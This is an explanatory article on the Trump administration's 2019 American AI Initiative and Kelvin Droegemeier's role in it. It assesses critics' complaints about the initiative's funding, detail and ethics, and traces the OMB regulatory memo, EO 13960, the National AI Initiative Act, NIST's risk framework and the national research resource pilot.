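# The American AI Initiative of 2019 under Kelvin Droegemeier: its critics and its legacy

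## The 2019 order and the complaint that it lacked money and detail

The American AI Initiative was the first Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (the 2019 order). The order directed federal agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more government data and computing power to researchers, train workers, help write technical standards and keep rivals from acquiring American technology. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did much of the drafting. Its director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, had taken office on 11 January.

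Critics responded to the order within days. Most liked its list of priorities, but they objected that it brought no new money, gave few specifics, paid little attention to ethics, safety and civil liberties, and put competition with other countries first. The complaints about money and detail are the easiest to check, because the order is short and the government has since published figures for what its civilian agencies devote to AI research.

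Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate research policy across agencies. It is small (about 80 people in 2019, including interns and contractors) and awards no research grants. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more direct power because it prepares the president's annual budget request and issues binding instructions to agencies. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can set priorities, assign tasks and fix deadlines, but it cannot make an appropriation, the law by which Congress gives an agency money to spend.

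### What the order required

The order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), fills six pages of the Federal Register and opens with five principles. The United States must drive technological breakthroughs, develop technical standards and lower barriers to deploying AI, train workers, foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and open foreign markets to American AI firms while guarding the technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

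Six objectives for agencies follow, and they cover much of the same ground:

- sustained investment in research and development (R&D)
- better access to federal data, models and computing resources
- fewer barriers to the use of AI
- technical standards that limit vulnerability to attack
- training for researchers and users
- an action plan, under a separate national security memorandum of the same date, to protect the American lead

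The order assigned coordination to the Select Committee on AI, a group of agency heads within the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body through which presidents coordinate research policy. The committee's co-chairs decide which agencies must carry out the order. Most of the order's practical content is a set of tasks with deadlines.

| Deadline | Task | Who |
|---|---|---|
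| 90 days (12 May 2019) | Ask the public which federal data and models AI researchers need | OMB |
| | Investigate what limits access to those data and models | OMB, Select Committee |
| | Recommend education and workforce measures | Select Committee |
| 120 days (11 June 2019) | Update guidance for agencies' inventories of data and source code | OMB |
| | Give the president a plan to protect the US advantage in AI | National security adviser, with OSTP |
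| 180 days (10 August 2019) | Consider ways to improve the data researchers most want | All agencies |
| | Report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | Select Committee |
| | Issue a memorandum on regulating private uses of AI | OMB, with OSTP and others |
| | Publish a plan for federal work on technical standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

The order also gave regulatory agencies 180 days from the date of OMB's memorandum to submit plans for complying with it. Each year, research agencies had to list their AI programs and estimate the spending on each within 90 days of receiving their appropriations.

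### How far the initiative was Droegemeier's

OSTP wrote much of the order, according to Cornillie's analysis for Bloomberg Government, *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*. That does not make the order Droegemeier's work, because the White House was working on AI policy before he became OSTP director, a post that had been vacant for two years. The White House held an AI summit and chartered the Select Committee in May 2018, and it began revising the national AI research plan that August.

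Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy and later US chief technology officer, was the public face of the initiative. He explained the strategy in a *Wired* article when it came out and, as Federal News Network reported, presented the first official AI spending figures that September. Kratsios and a deputy, Lynne Parker, but not Droegemeier, signed the first annual report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020).

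Droegemeier answered questions about the initiative at a congressional hearing on 24 July 2019, transcribed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2020* (2020). In his spoken opening statement, he focused on a new committee to improve research environments, covering matters such as harassment, foreign influence and paperwork, and mentioned AI by name only as one of his staff's fields of expertise. When Representative Robert Aderholt asked about the initiative, Droegemeier said it had three parts: R&D, workforce development and a regulatory framework. He said that the government was spending "about a billion dollars a year" on AI R&D outside the Defense Department and classified programs, and that OSTP's job was to see that agencies' budgets matched the national research plan.

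Droegemeier did claim partnerships among government, companies, universities and nonprofits as "a really critical part of my personal agenda coming into OSTP". He compared American research to a V8 engine running on six cylinders and said partnerships would fire the other two. The revised research plan of June 2019 did add partnerships as an eighth strategy, but the revision had started five months before he took office. Later in the hearing, he credited Kratsios with leading OSTP's technology portfolio. On this evidence, Droegemeier ran the office that carried out the initiative and defended it to the people who controlled the money, but was not its author.

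### The complaint about money

On the day of the signing, O'Brien (2019) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence* that the plan lacked funding details and that the administration was leaving the money to Congress. Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told O'Brien that other countries, especially China, were investing much more aggressively and closing the gap. Vanian (2019), in *Fortune*'s *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, contrasted the lack of an American figure with pledges of nearly $1.85 billion by 2022 from France and $1.3 billion from Britain. Darrell West, in Brookings' *Assessing Trump's artificial intelligence executive order*, predicted that without additional funding the initiative "likely will fall flat".

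Some of the comparisons with China were unreliable. Vanian described $150 billion as the size China hoped its AI industry would reach by 2030, while West treated the same sum as money that China was committing over a decade. Droegemeier said at the hearing that a Chinese total might cover ten years, or might include the full budget of a project in which AI was only a small part. The French and British pledges make a fairer comparison, and Washington had no comparable pledge in February 2019.

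The order could not provide new money because the Constitution leaves appropriations to Congress. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, acknowledged this in *President Trump's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He headed one of his three concerns "Show me the money", but granted that the order "does not and cannot" appropriate new funds and concluded that the administration would have to work with Congress. William Carter, in *The American AI Initiative*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also accepted the limit but pointed out that the White House can still direct departments to put existing money and staff into AI. He wrote that an administration that could find $5 billion for a border wall without Congress could surely find a few billion for AI. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, whom Vanian quoted, thought that moving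 existing funds around would not be enough and that the president should ask Congress for large increases.

So the absence of appropriations from the order proves little. A better test is whether the White House steered existing funds toward AI and asked for more, since both were within its power.

The order directs agency spending only weakly. Under section 4, heads of research agencies "shall consider AI as an agency R&D priority", as appropriate to their missions, and take that into account in their budget proposals for fiscal 2020 and later. They "shall budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". The section sets no figure, minimum share or growth rate, so each agency decides what is appropriate. Section 10(b) also makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations". An agency could comply by reporting what it already spent. Reporting is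 the only firm requirement in section 4, and it had some value. Cornillie noted in February 2019 that the government had never published an estimate of its AI research spending, and by September it had one.

The first budget request after the order sought to cut research funding rather than increase it. The request, for fiscal 2020 (October 2019 to September 2020), reached Congress in March 2019. At the July hearing, Representative Matt Cartwright read out the proposed cuts: 12% at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of academic AI research, 13% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 17% at the Energy Department's Office of Science and 30% at NIST, which the order had put in charge of the standards plan a month before the request. Cartwright also quoted a 2017 article in which Droegemeier had argued against research cuts, and asked whether Droegemeier had advised the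 president on these. Droegemeier said no, explaining, "That budget was already in place when I arrived". The dates support this, although Droegemeier had also publicly called the same budget "an important down payment on America's future". The subcommittee rejected the cuts.

Cuts to whole agencies do not show how AI funding changed within them. Because of the order, the Networking and Information Technology R&D program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, began an official series of figures on AI spending. The series covers only non-defense AI R&D, which excludes classified programs and the largest spender, the Defense Department. Cornillie put AI-related programs in the Pentagon's fiscal 2019 research request at about $1.9 billion. The figures below come from two of the National Science and Technology Council's yearly supplements to the president's budget, the *NITRD Supplement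 to the President's FY2021 Budget* (2020) and the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). "Enacted" is what agencies planned to spend on AI once Congress had passed their appropriations, and "actual" is what they later reported spending.

| Non-defense AI R&D, $ million | President's request | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 | – | – | 1,114.6 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | 1,426.0 |
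| Fiscal 2021 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | – |

The 2020 request was about 13% below what agencies had spent on AI the year before. The gap may be due to ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, which reported $170.2 million of AI work in 2019 and none in 2020. Without ARPA-E, the 2019 total would have been $944.4 million, slightly under the request. Even by that comparison, the White House asked for roughly level funding in the first budget after declaring AI a priority. The enacted figure was 15% higher than the request.

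Unlike the previous request, the one in February 2020 was drawn up after Droegemeier took office. It proposed raising non-defense AI R&D by 34% over the enacted level, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said put it "on a path to double" by fiscal 2022. NSF would get $321.5 million of the $384.2 million increase. But the same budget would cut total federal R&D by 8.8%, from $156.0 billion to $142.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). This was Carter's redirection on a large scale, with cuts to other fields of research paying for AI. AI funding did not rise at every agency, either. The annual report advertised an additional $50 million for AI-related research on chronic disease at NIH, but the budget supplement showed NIH's total AI funding falling from $193.9 million to $176.8 million.

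Enacted AI funding for 2021 was $1,534.4 million, slightly above the administration's request and 38% above actual spending in 2019. But NSF, the centerpiece of the plan, ended up with $582.0 million for AI against a request of $831.2 million. The total still exceeded the request largely because NIH reported $333.6 million, nearly twice its request.

Part of that increase may be a change in counting. The earlier supplement gave $1,118.3 million for fiscal 2020 and the later one $1,426.0 million for the same year. NIH, NSF and one Agriculture Department institute account for $287 million of the $308 million difference. The agencies may have spent more on AI than they had planned, or they may have relabeled existing work as AI. The later supplement labels the column "actual" in the heading and "enacted" in a note. Comparing years only within the same supplement gives growth of 0.3% from 2019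 to 2020 and 7.6% from 2020 to 2021, or about 8% in all. True growth over the two years therefore lies between 8% and 38%, and the published totals do not narrow the range further.

Some of the money was new. Seven National AI Research Institutes, university-based centers that NSF leads with other agencies, started in fiscal 2020 with $33.6 million, and the program grew to $74.4 million the next year. The fiscal 2022 request, which the Biden administration wrote, was $1.67 billion, short of the about $1.95 billion needed to double the 2020 baseline as promised.

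Outside advisers recommended much more spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for federal AI R&D of $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. The request for that year was $3.3 billion, according to NITRD's public dashboard. Even that figure overstates the growth since earlier years, because the series has included unclassified Defense Department money since the fiscal 2023 edition. Federal Budget IQ (2023) noted that this change makes years hard to compare.

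The administration had an argument for spending less. It wrote in its annual report that the federal government "cannot — and should not — be the primary driver" of American innovation and should pay for long-term research that companies neglect. Droegemeier told the House that private firms invested about $380 billion a year in R&D of all kinds. This is a respectable case against the CNAS figure, but it does not explain why the administration sought deep cuts at NSF, which funds that kind of long-term research.

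### The complaint about detail

Carter called the order "notably short on specifics". Kate Crawford, co-director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told O'Brien that AI policy, unlike an autonomous vehicle, runs off the road without a detailed plan. The most awkward gap, which Baker found, is in the definitions. Section 9(a) defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research on core AI techniques, prototypes, data sets and standards for AI. Because this definition uses the term it defines, it does not explain what counts as AI.

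Baker feared that agencies could not set priorities for, fund or regulate something they could not identify. Officials did run into this problem. Droegemeier told Aderholt that one difficulty in adding up the spending was "how do you define AI?", and that OSTP was using the definition in the previous year's John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. The law therefore already contained a working definition when the order came out, and the drafters could have cited it.

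NITRD still had to decide what counted as AI research. It set up a category for research that is mainly about AI and had agencies report separately the AI content of work in other categories. Chips built for neural networks went into the AI category, while robots and general brain-inspired computing stayed in the others. Judgments like these could lead to revisions like the one that changed the 2020 total by more than a quarter, though nothing in the supplements links that revision to the order's wording.

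The order is more specific about tasks, as opposed to terms, than its critics allowed. It names an official or body for each task in the table above and gives a date. But it sets no targets for results, such as the number of data sets to release, hours of supercomputer time to set aside or students to train. Nearly every dated task ends in a document, and one requires agencies only to "consider methods" of improving their data. Cornillie, who counted 11 directives, observed that the order had no long-term milestones for judging success and that some directives restated existing policy. Sharing government data with AI researchers had been federal policy since the Obama administration's AI strategy of October 2016.

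The order did set deadlines, which made delays easy to identify. NIST's standards plan is dated 9 August 2019, one day before its deadline. OMB's public request for ideas about data was due in May but appeared in July. Its memorandum on regulating AI, due in August 2019, came out as a draft in January 2020 and in final form that November, 15 months late. Regulatory agencies could not start their compliance plans until then, so that part of the initiative had barely begun when Droegemeier left office in January 2021.

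## The complaint about ethics, safety and civil liberties

The 2019 order mentions civil liberties seven times and privacy more often, and one of its five principles includes protecting both. The Federal Register text does not contain the words "ethics", "bias", "fairness", "discrimination" or "civil rights". Civil liberties are mainly freedoms from government intrusion, while civil rights concern equal treatment. The order has no language about unequal treatment, which was the subject of much of the criticism in 2019. Critics objected, for example, to software that works worse for women or for people with dark skin.

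### What the wording required

Three of the seven mentions appear in statements of policy and objectives and assign no task. The other four appear in two assignments. Agencies considering opening their data to AI researchers must work with their senior privacy officials to identify the protections that wider access would require. OMB had to write a 2020 regulatory memo that would advance innovation "while upholding civil liberties, privacy, and American values", and to publish a draft for comment first.

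The data duty protects people whose records end up in a training set, but it does not cover how a system trained on those records later affects anyone. The order left that question to OMB. Under Section 10(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so only the White House could hold an agency to these terms.

### What the critics wanted

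The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, objected to how the government was making AI policy. On the day of the signing, EPIC's *White House Executive Order on AI Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* (2019) called for public input and proposed the group's Universal Guidelines for AI as a basis for legislation. Its policy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, complained in MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* that the White House's report on its 2018 AI summit did not mention accountability, transparency, ethics or fairness. The order does not mention them either. Section 6(b) of the order does require public comment on OMB's draft memo, the document that mattered most for EPIC's concerns, so MuckRock was wrong to say that the order invites public feedback only once, on federal data.

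Kate Crawford, who wanted a detailed plan, also told O'Brien that the administration had to take AI's ethical challenges seriously. She welcomed the administration's intention to regulate AI across different industries. Bradford Newman, a lawyer campaigning for a new AI regulator, told O'Brien that the order did too little for workers AI might displace.

Baker asked why the attorney general had no role in protecting privacy. Many agencies would be releasing large data sets to contractors, universities and companies, and he feared that some would settle privacy questions with "narrow-minded and overly aggressive legal analysis". He wanted a further directive giving the Justice Department a central role. The order leaves privacy to officials inside the same agencies it tells to release more data, so his worry about their independence was reasonable.

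Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, appreciated the order's "repeated nods to civil liberties and privacy" but thought it was mostly rhetoric. In JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI*, he argued that presidents generally cannot force agencies to adopt particular policies, and that only Congress could require safety standards or strengthen the social safety net. He did think presidents had considerable influence over government purchasing. No government, he wrote, should buy AI without understanding how it works and having a way to audit and challenge its decisions, and vendors should have to waive trade secrecy when someone brings a challenge. The order contains no such requirements.

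In Nextgov's *White House's Race to Maintain AI Dominance Misses Opportunity*, the journalist Kate Kaye compared the order with 22 AI strategy documents from governments in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. She wrote that all of these governments discussed ethical principles and most mentioned transparency in automated decisions. Japan's strategy covered liability and the diversity of AI developers, and Singapore's framework stressed human autonomy. The American order mentioned civil liberties and privacy "with no elaboration". Her comparison shows that the order was unusual in what it left out, but because she compared documents rather than results, it does not show that the other governments protected people better.

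Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, said in Congress on 26 June 2019 that the order and the new national research plan treated ethics, when they mentioned it at all, "as an add-on rather than an integral component" of AI research (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019, transcript).

### What "safety" meant in 2019

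The order mentions "safe testing and deployment" of AI once, and its other references to safety concern the handling of data. For the critics, an unsafe system was usually one that failed or discriminated in ordinary use. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that an Amazon product she tested made no errors on white men but erred on 31% of women of color. She also cited a study in which pedestrian-tracking software missed children more often than adults. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute described hiring systems that discriminated against women, and said that even a perfectly accurate system could do harm if its purpose was to track vulnerable people.

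Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, described image classifiers that misread a whole room once researchers added an elephant to the picture. He proposed that government and industry work together on safety, for example by checking whether "a big image classifier" would serve people effectively.

None of the critics above objected that the order ignored catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a highly capable system. Kaye came closest when she warned that careless development could do irreparable harm to humanity "as we know it", but her examples were predictive policing, credit scoring and lost jobs. Representative Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, did note that it had examined artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, in the previous Congress. Johnson opened the hearing by distinguishing AI built for specific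 tasks, which already existed, from the "hostile terminators" of film. The complaint that the order neglected safety was therefore about existing products, and it would be a mistake to read later concerns into it.

### Competition and foreign talent

In an otherwise favorable review for CSIS, William Carter made the most careful objection to the order's competitive framing. He accepted that Chinese theft of intellectual property was an important issue, but warned that the order's allusion to it could become the strategy's "Achilles heel" if it set an adversarial, self-interested tone with partners or became an excuse to restrict the movement of people, investment and technology. He also thought the order contained little about allies, whose strengths included Japanese robotics and Canadian machine learning. The order mentions allies and foreign partners three times, but the only related task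 is to "explore opportunities" for collaboration.

Section 7 applies the order's competitive framing to individuals. Agencies that fund education must consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and service programs, and those programs "shall give preference to American citizens, to the extent permitted by law". They range from high school fellowships to awards for early-career university faculty. JURIST reported Calo's reply that every serious engineering department is full of people from abroad and enriched by them. Even Baker, who praised the order for protecting American technology, wanted immigration policies that would "attract, educate and retain the best AI minds".

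The section does not affect visas or bar foreign researchers from ordinary grants, so its direct effect was narrow. A government can also reasonably spend training money on its own citizens. The order's weakness is that it has no matching measure to attract foreign researchers, although it declares AI leadership "of paramount importance" to national security.

The case for putting competition first is that the leading country's values spread with its technology. Erik Brynjolfsson told O'Brien that China's values on surveillance, privacy and democracy differ greatly from the West's, and that the West must maintain and even extend its technological strength if its values are to thrive. Clark similarly told the House committee that AI systems carry the values of the people who build them, so a society that falls behind will live partly under someone else's values.

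This is a good argument for wanting to lead, but it does not excuse neglecting ethics at home. Brynjolfsson himself said that policymakers should think hard about values as well as push the technology forward. Johnson started from the same premise but emphasized ethics, arguing that a country that failed to take it seriously would lose its chance to set international norms.

### The administration's first replies

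By the time of Johnson's hearing, the administration could cite two documents, one of which was the national AI research plan it had revised that month. Lucas listed the plan's priorities, which included understanding the "ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI" and making AI systems safe and secure. Both goals came from the Obama administration's 2016 plan, and the Trump administration deserves credit for keeping them. But a research plan guides what agencies study. It does not govern how a company screens job applicants or make each AI project consider ethics, the requirement Johnson wanted. Clark suggested that NSF could impose that requirement through its grant conditions.

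The other was a set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States endorsed them in May 2019. They call for fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, so within about three months of the order, the government had endorsed most of the terms missing from it. The principles are not legally binding. Johnson acknowledged the endorsement but said the hard work lay in turning them into "concrete, effective action".

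Droegemeier's opening statements to Congress did not emphasize these concerns about AI. In July 2019, he told the House Committee on Appropriations that he wanted the highest standards of "integrity, ethics, and safety", but he was talking about conduct in laboratories and classrooms. In February 2020, he named AI first among the "industries of the future" that would keep America ahead, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the Administration's Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021).

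### The 2020 regulatory memo

OMB gave the fuller reply. On 7 January 2020, the White House announced ten draft principles for regulating private uses of AI. The press release, reprinted in Wright's *White House Proposes U.S. AI Regulatory Principles* (2020), listed three goals: public engagement, trustworthy AI and limiting "Regulatory Overreach". Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer, called the principles "the American approach to address the challenging technical and ethical issues" of AI. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) followed on 13 January and gave the public 60 days to respond.

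OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, on 17 November. Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. The ten principles then guide agencies whether they write a rule or choose a milder measure. The table compares the principles with Vought's January draft memorandum (2020).

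| Principle | Main instruction to agencies | Change from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable, trustworthy AI | Adds health, safety and security to the listed risks |
| Public participation | Let people comment throughout rulemaking | "Should" becomes "must" |
| Scientific integrity | Use high-quality evidence | Adds a duty to state a clear public need; drops a reminder about training data |
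| Risk assessment | Decide which risks are acceptable | Adds a comparison with the risk that exists without AI |
| Benefits and costs | Weigh all social costs and benefits, and who bears them | Drops a passage on data quality and changes in human work |
| Flexibility | Set performance goals, not technical designs | Adds a warning against mandates that harm innovation |
| Fairness | Consider whether AI raises or lowers discrimination | Adds uses that violate anti-discrimination law |
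| Disclosure | Consider when people should know AI is in use | Adds explanations that non-experts can follow |
| Safety and security | Encourage safe design and resistance to attack | Adds national security |
| Coordination | Share experience across agencies | Ties this to the White House's existing review of regulations |

The final text is firmer than the draft on public comment, discrimination law and disclosure, and it acknowledges that narrowly tailored rules can help American companies compete. But it also gives agencies new reasons not to regulate, including a warning that excessive caution could undermine American leadership.

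The final memo also dropped a sentence from Vought's draft that expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which the draft called "more theoretical" and described as AI that might be conscious, match people across many fields or improve itself. The final memo still focuses on "narrow" AI built for specific tasks. An appendix to both versions warns that an AI application pursuing its defined goals may depart from what people intended, with consequences for safety and civil rights. This is an early official statement of what researchers call the alignment problem. For higher-risk systems, the appendix tells agencies to consider backup systems and "capability control methods" for when AI fails, but it does not require either.

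Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed more about whether the memo was wise than about what it said. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans* (2020) described it as reaffirming a "light-touch" framework. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the memo's focus on risk and its preference for sector-specific rules, and found its ten principles consistent with the advice of leading experts on AI ethics. It objected that the principles formed a checklist agencies had to complete before regulating, and that the memo contained much about the promise of AI but little about large-scale corporate surveillance or discrimination.

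That criticism is largely right, although much of the checklist was old, since agencies already had to weigh costs and benefits under a 1993 executive order. The imbalance is clearer in the compliance plans that the memo required. Agencies had to report regulatory barriers to AI and any rules they were planning, but not harms that existing rules failed to cover.

### Hiring software under the memo

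Brookings, for example, named hiring software as an area that the Labor Department would have to examine. The department could consider requiring federal contractors to test résumé-screening software for discrimination.

The department would first have to explain the problem. The memo lists preventing unlawful discrimination as one of the justifications, so this step is easy. Next, the department would ask whether existing law is adequate. Federal law already forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whatever tools they use, so officials could stop here and publish guidance on how the law applies to software. They would also have to consider voluntary standards, pilot programs and private certification.

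If the department still wanted a rule, it would compare several versions and estimate the costs and benefits of each, in money where possible. The testing costs are fairly easy to estimate. The benefit to a qualified applicant whom the software would otherwise have rejected is harder to price, because that person may never learn why they weren't interviewed. The memo allows agencies to describe such benefits in words and tells them to consider fairness and dignity, but benefits are easier to discount when they have no dollar value.

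The comparison with existing practice could decide the matter. Suppose human recruiters and the software each advance 20% of men, but the recruiters advance 13% of women and the software 15%. Women's rate is 65% of men's with recruiters and 75% with the software. Both are below 80%, the threshold federal agencies have used since 1978 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Yet under the memo, if AI lessens a risk that would otherwise exist, regulations "presumably should permit that application". Anti-discrimination law would still apply, since the memo cannot override a statute. But where the department had discretion, under the memo it would lean toward allowing the software rather than holding it to the 80% mark.

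A rule that got through these steps should set a standard for results and leave the technical design to vendors. The department would then take public comments and, if the rule was significant, send it through White House review. Several of these steps are sensible, and none forbids a rule. But the department could drop the idea at almost any of them, and the memo does not require an agency to justify doing nothing.

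During the same period, the housing department completed a rule on discrimination claims that suggests how the administration weighed fairness. Brookings reported that the rule ignored the new challenges of AI and made it impossible for plaintiffs to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them.

### The December 2020 order on government use

The memo left out the government's own use of AI. Trump addressed that on 3 December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, printed in the Federal Register (2020). Unlike the 2019 order, it names civil rights, and it does so repeatedly. It says that agencies "shall adhere" to nine principles. Their AI must be:

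- lawful and respectful of the nation's values
- purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh the risks
- accurate, reliable and effective
- safe, secure and resilient
- understandable
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles
- regularly monitored
- transparent
- accountable

To back these up, the order requires each agency to compile an inventory of its AI uses every year, share it with other agencies and publish it as far as practicable. Each agency must also check the AI it already uses against the order and, within 120 days of completing the inventory, produce a plan to fix or retire any application that falls short. Agencies must be able to switch off systems that do not perform as intended, and must audit their safeguards. These requirements go well beyond anything on ethics in the 2019 order, and they meet part of Calo's demand because they cover AI that agencies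 buy as well as AI they build. But the order does not require vendors to waive trade secrecy, and it gives people affected by a decision no way to challenge it.

The order has wide exclusions. It does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, AI inside common commercial products, or research. Inventories leave out classified and "sensitive" uses, and agencies may withhold sensitive law enforcement information from the public. Buolamwini had told the House committee that the government was monitoring social media to inform immigration decisions. The nine principles could apply to such a system, but an agency could keep the system off the public list by calling it sensitive. Like the 2019 order, this one creates no enforceable right.

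It also came late, seven weeks before Trump left office. The inventories were not due until months after that, so the administration that wrote the nine principles never had to apply them to a published list of its own systems.

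## What the Biden administration kept and changed

President Joe Biden left both of Trump's AI orders in force when he took office on 20 January 2021. His administration therefore inherited the unfinished work they required, including the first inventories of government AI and the regulatory agencies' compliance plans. It also inherited the National AI Initiative Act, which had become law on 1 January.

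### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress passed the Act as part of the annual defense bill. ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* recounted that Trump vetoed the bill because it did not address Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts, and that Congress overrode the veto. The override gave Trump's AI initiative a basis in statute, although his veto had nothing to do with AI.

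The White House still claimed credit, announcing that the Act had "codified into law and expanded" the administration's existing policies. That is accurate on most subjects.

| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Select Committee, chartered in 2018 | A permanent committee, a coordinating office and a panel of outside advisers |
| Research plan | Revised in 2019 | A new plan within two years, then updates at least every three years |
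| Spending figures | Yearly totals through NITRD | A yearly budget report to Congress |
| Research institutes | Seven started in 2020 | A legal basis and five-year awards |
| Standards | NIST's plan of August 2019 | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| Computing | Instructions to agencies to give AI priority | A task force to plan a shared national resource |

Much of the design came from Congress, however. A House Science Committee (2020) draft dated 11 March 2020 already provided for the coordinating office. Representative Johnson, who had complained that the order treated ethics as an add-on, introduced the bill that month with Lucas and other members of both parties.

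The final text of the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), in the U.S. Code, fixes several faults critics had found in the 2019 order. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives people set, replacing the order's circular definition. The research plan must include metrics for judging progress. The text refers throughout to bias, ethics and civil rights, all missing from the order. The outside advisers must include people from civil rights and disability rights groups, and a subcommittee must advise the president on police use of facial recognition.

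These are still duties to study and advise. Jack Clark had suggested making ethics a condition of NSF grants, but the Act only required NSF to report to Congress on options for doing so. Mercatus Center's *AI Policy Challenges* accurately described the law as covering "basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation". The advisers' first report was due by law in January 2022, but they did not hold their first meeting until that May.

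The Act authorized about $6.3 billion for AI over fiscal 2021 to 2025, including $4.8 billion for NSF and $1.15 billion for the Energy Department, but this only permitted Congress to appropriate the money later. For fiscal 2021, the Act authorized $868 million for AI research and education at NSF, while the agency's enacted AI research funding was $582 million. The two figures do not cover exactly the same activities, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation.

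OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, in the last days of Droegemeier's tenure. Lynne Parker, the roboticist who had signed the initiative's annual report with Kratsios, became the office's founding director, and the Select Committee was to oversee it, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021). Parker stayed on under Biden until August 2022.

The office supported the committees, answered questions about federal AI programs, spoke to outside groups and helped agencies share technology. It could not control agencies' budgets or punish them for missing deadlines. The advocacy group EPIC repeated its call for "actionable legal rights" against harm from algorithms in *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office Announced* (2021). Neither the office nor the Act provided such rights.

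### From the standards plan to NIST's risk framework

The 2019 order told NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for AI. The resulting plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), listed risk management as one of nine areas of focus and recommended research to prepare for standards on it. NIST did not propose a framework of its own. It was unsure how standards should deal with ethical issues, or whether the science was ready.

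In the Act, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI within two years, with common definitions of properties such as safety, fairness and bias. The framework could not require anyone to use particular products.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than a month late, according to the press release in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. No law requires a bank that wants to screen loan applications with AI to follow the framework, for example, but a bank that did would decide who is responsible for the system (govern), work out whom it could harm and how (map), test it for errors and bias (measure), and then fix, limit or abandon it (manage).

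NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* traces the framework to the Act, the 2019 standards plan and the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. The 2019 plan had recommended that the government appoint a coordinator for AI standards. NIST's *A Report to Congress* of March 2022 identifies Elham Tabassi as that coordinator, and she is also the named author of the framework. The 2019 order deserves credit for putting NIST to work on the subject early, but the framework itself came from Congress's instruction and two years of work under Biden.

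### From computing priorities to a shared research resource

The link is weaker for computing. The 2019 order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the heads of six agencies to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers "to the extent appropriate". It also called for the Select Committee's advice on cloud computing, which was due in August 2019 and appeared in November 2020. Both measures concerned the use of existing machines and services.

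The proposal for a shared national system came from Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who led Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). They campaigned for a "national research cloud" because university researchers could no longer afford the computing power that large companies used. Congress took up the idea in the Act, which created a 12-member task force to plan a National AI Research Resource that would offer computing, data and training to researchers and students.

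The Biden administration announced the task force's members in June 2021, with Parker as one of the two co-chairs. In January 2023 the task force proposed a system costing $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress did not fund it. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 instead gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which NSF did on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits.

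The pilot relied largely on computing time that agencies already had and on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It was still a pilot when Biden left office, and Stanford HAI kept asking the government to "establish and fund" the full resource after that. The critics' 2019 complaint about money applies at least as well to this program, which had a detailed plan and a published price.

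### What agencies did with the orders

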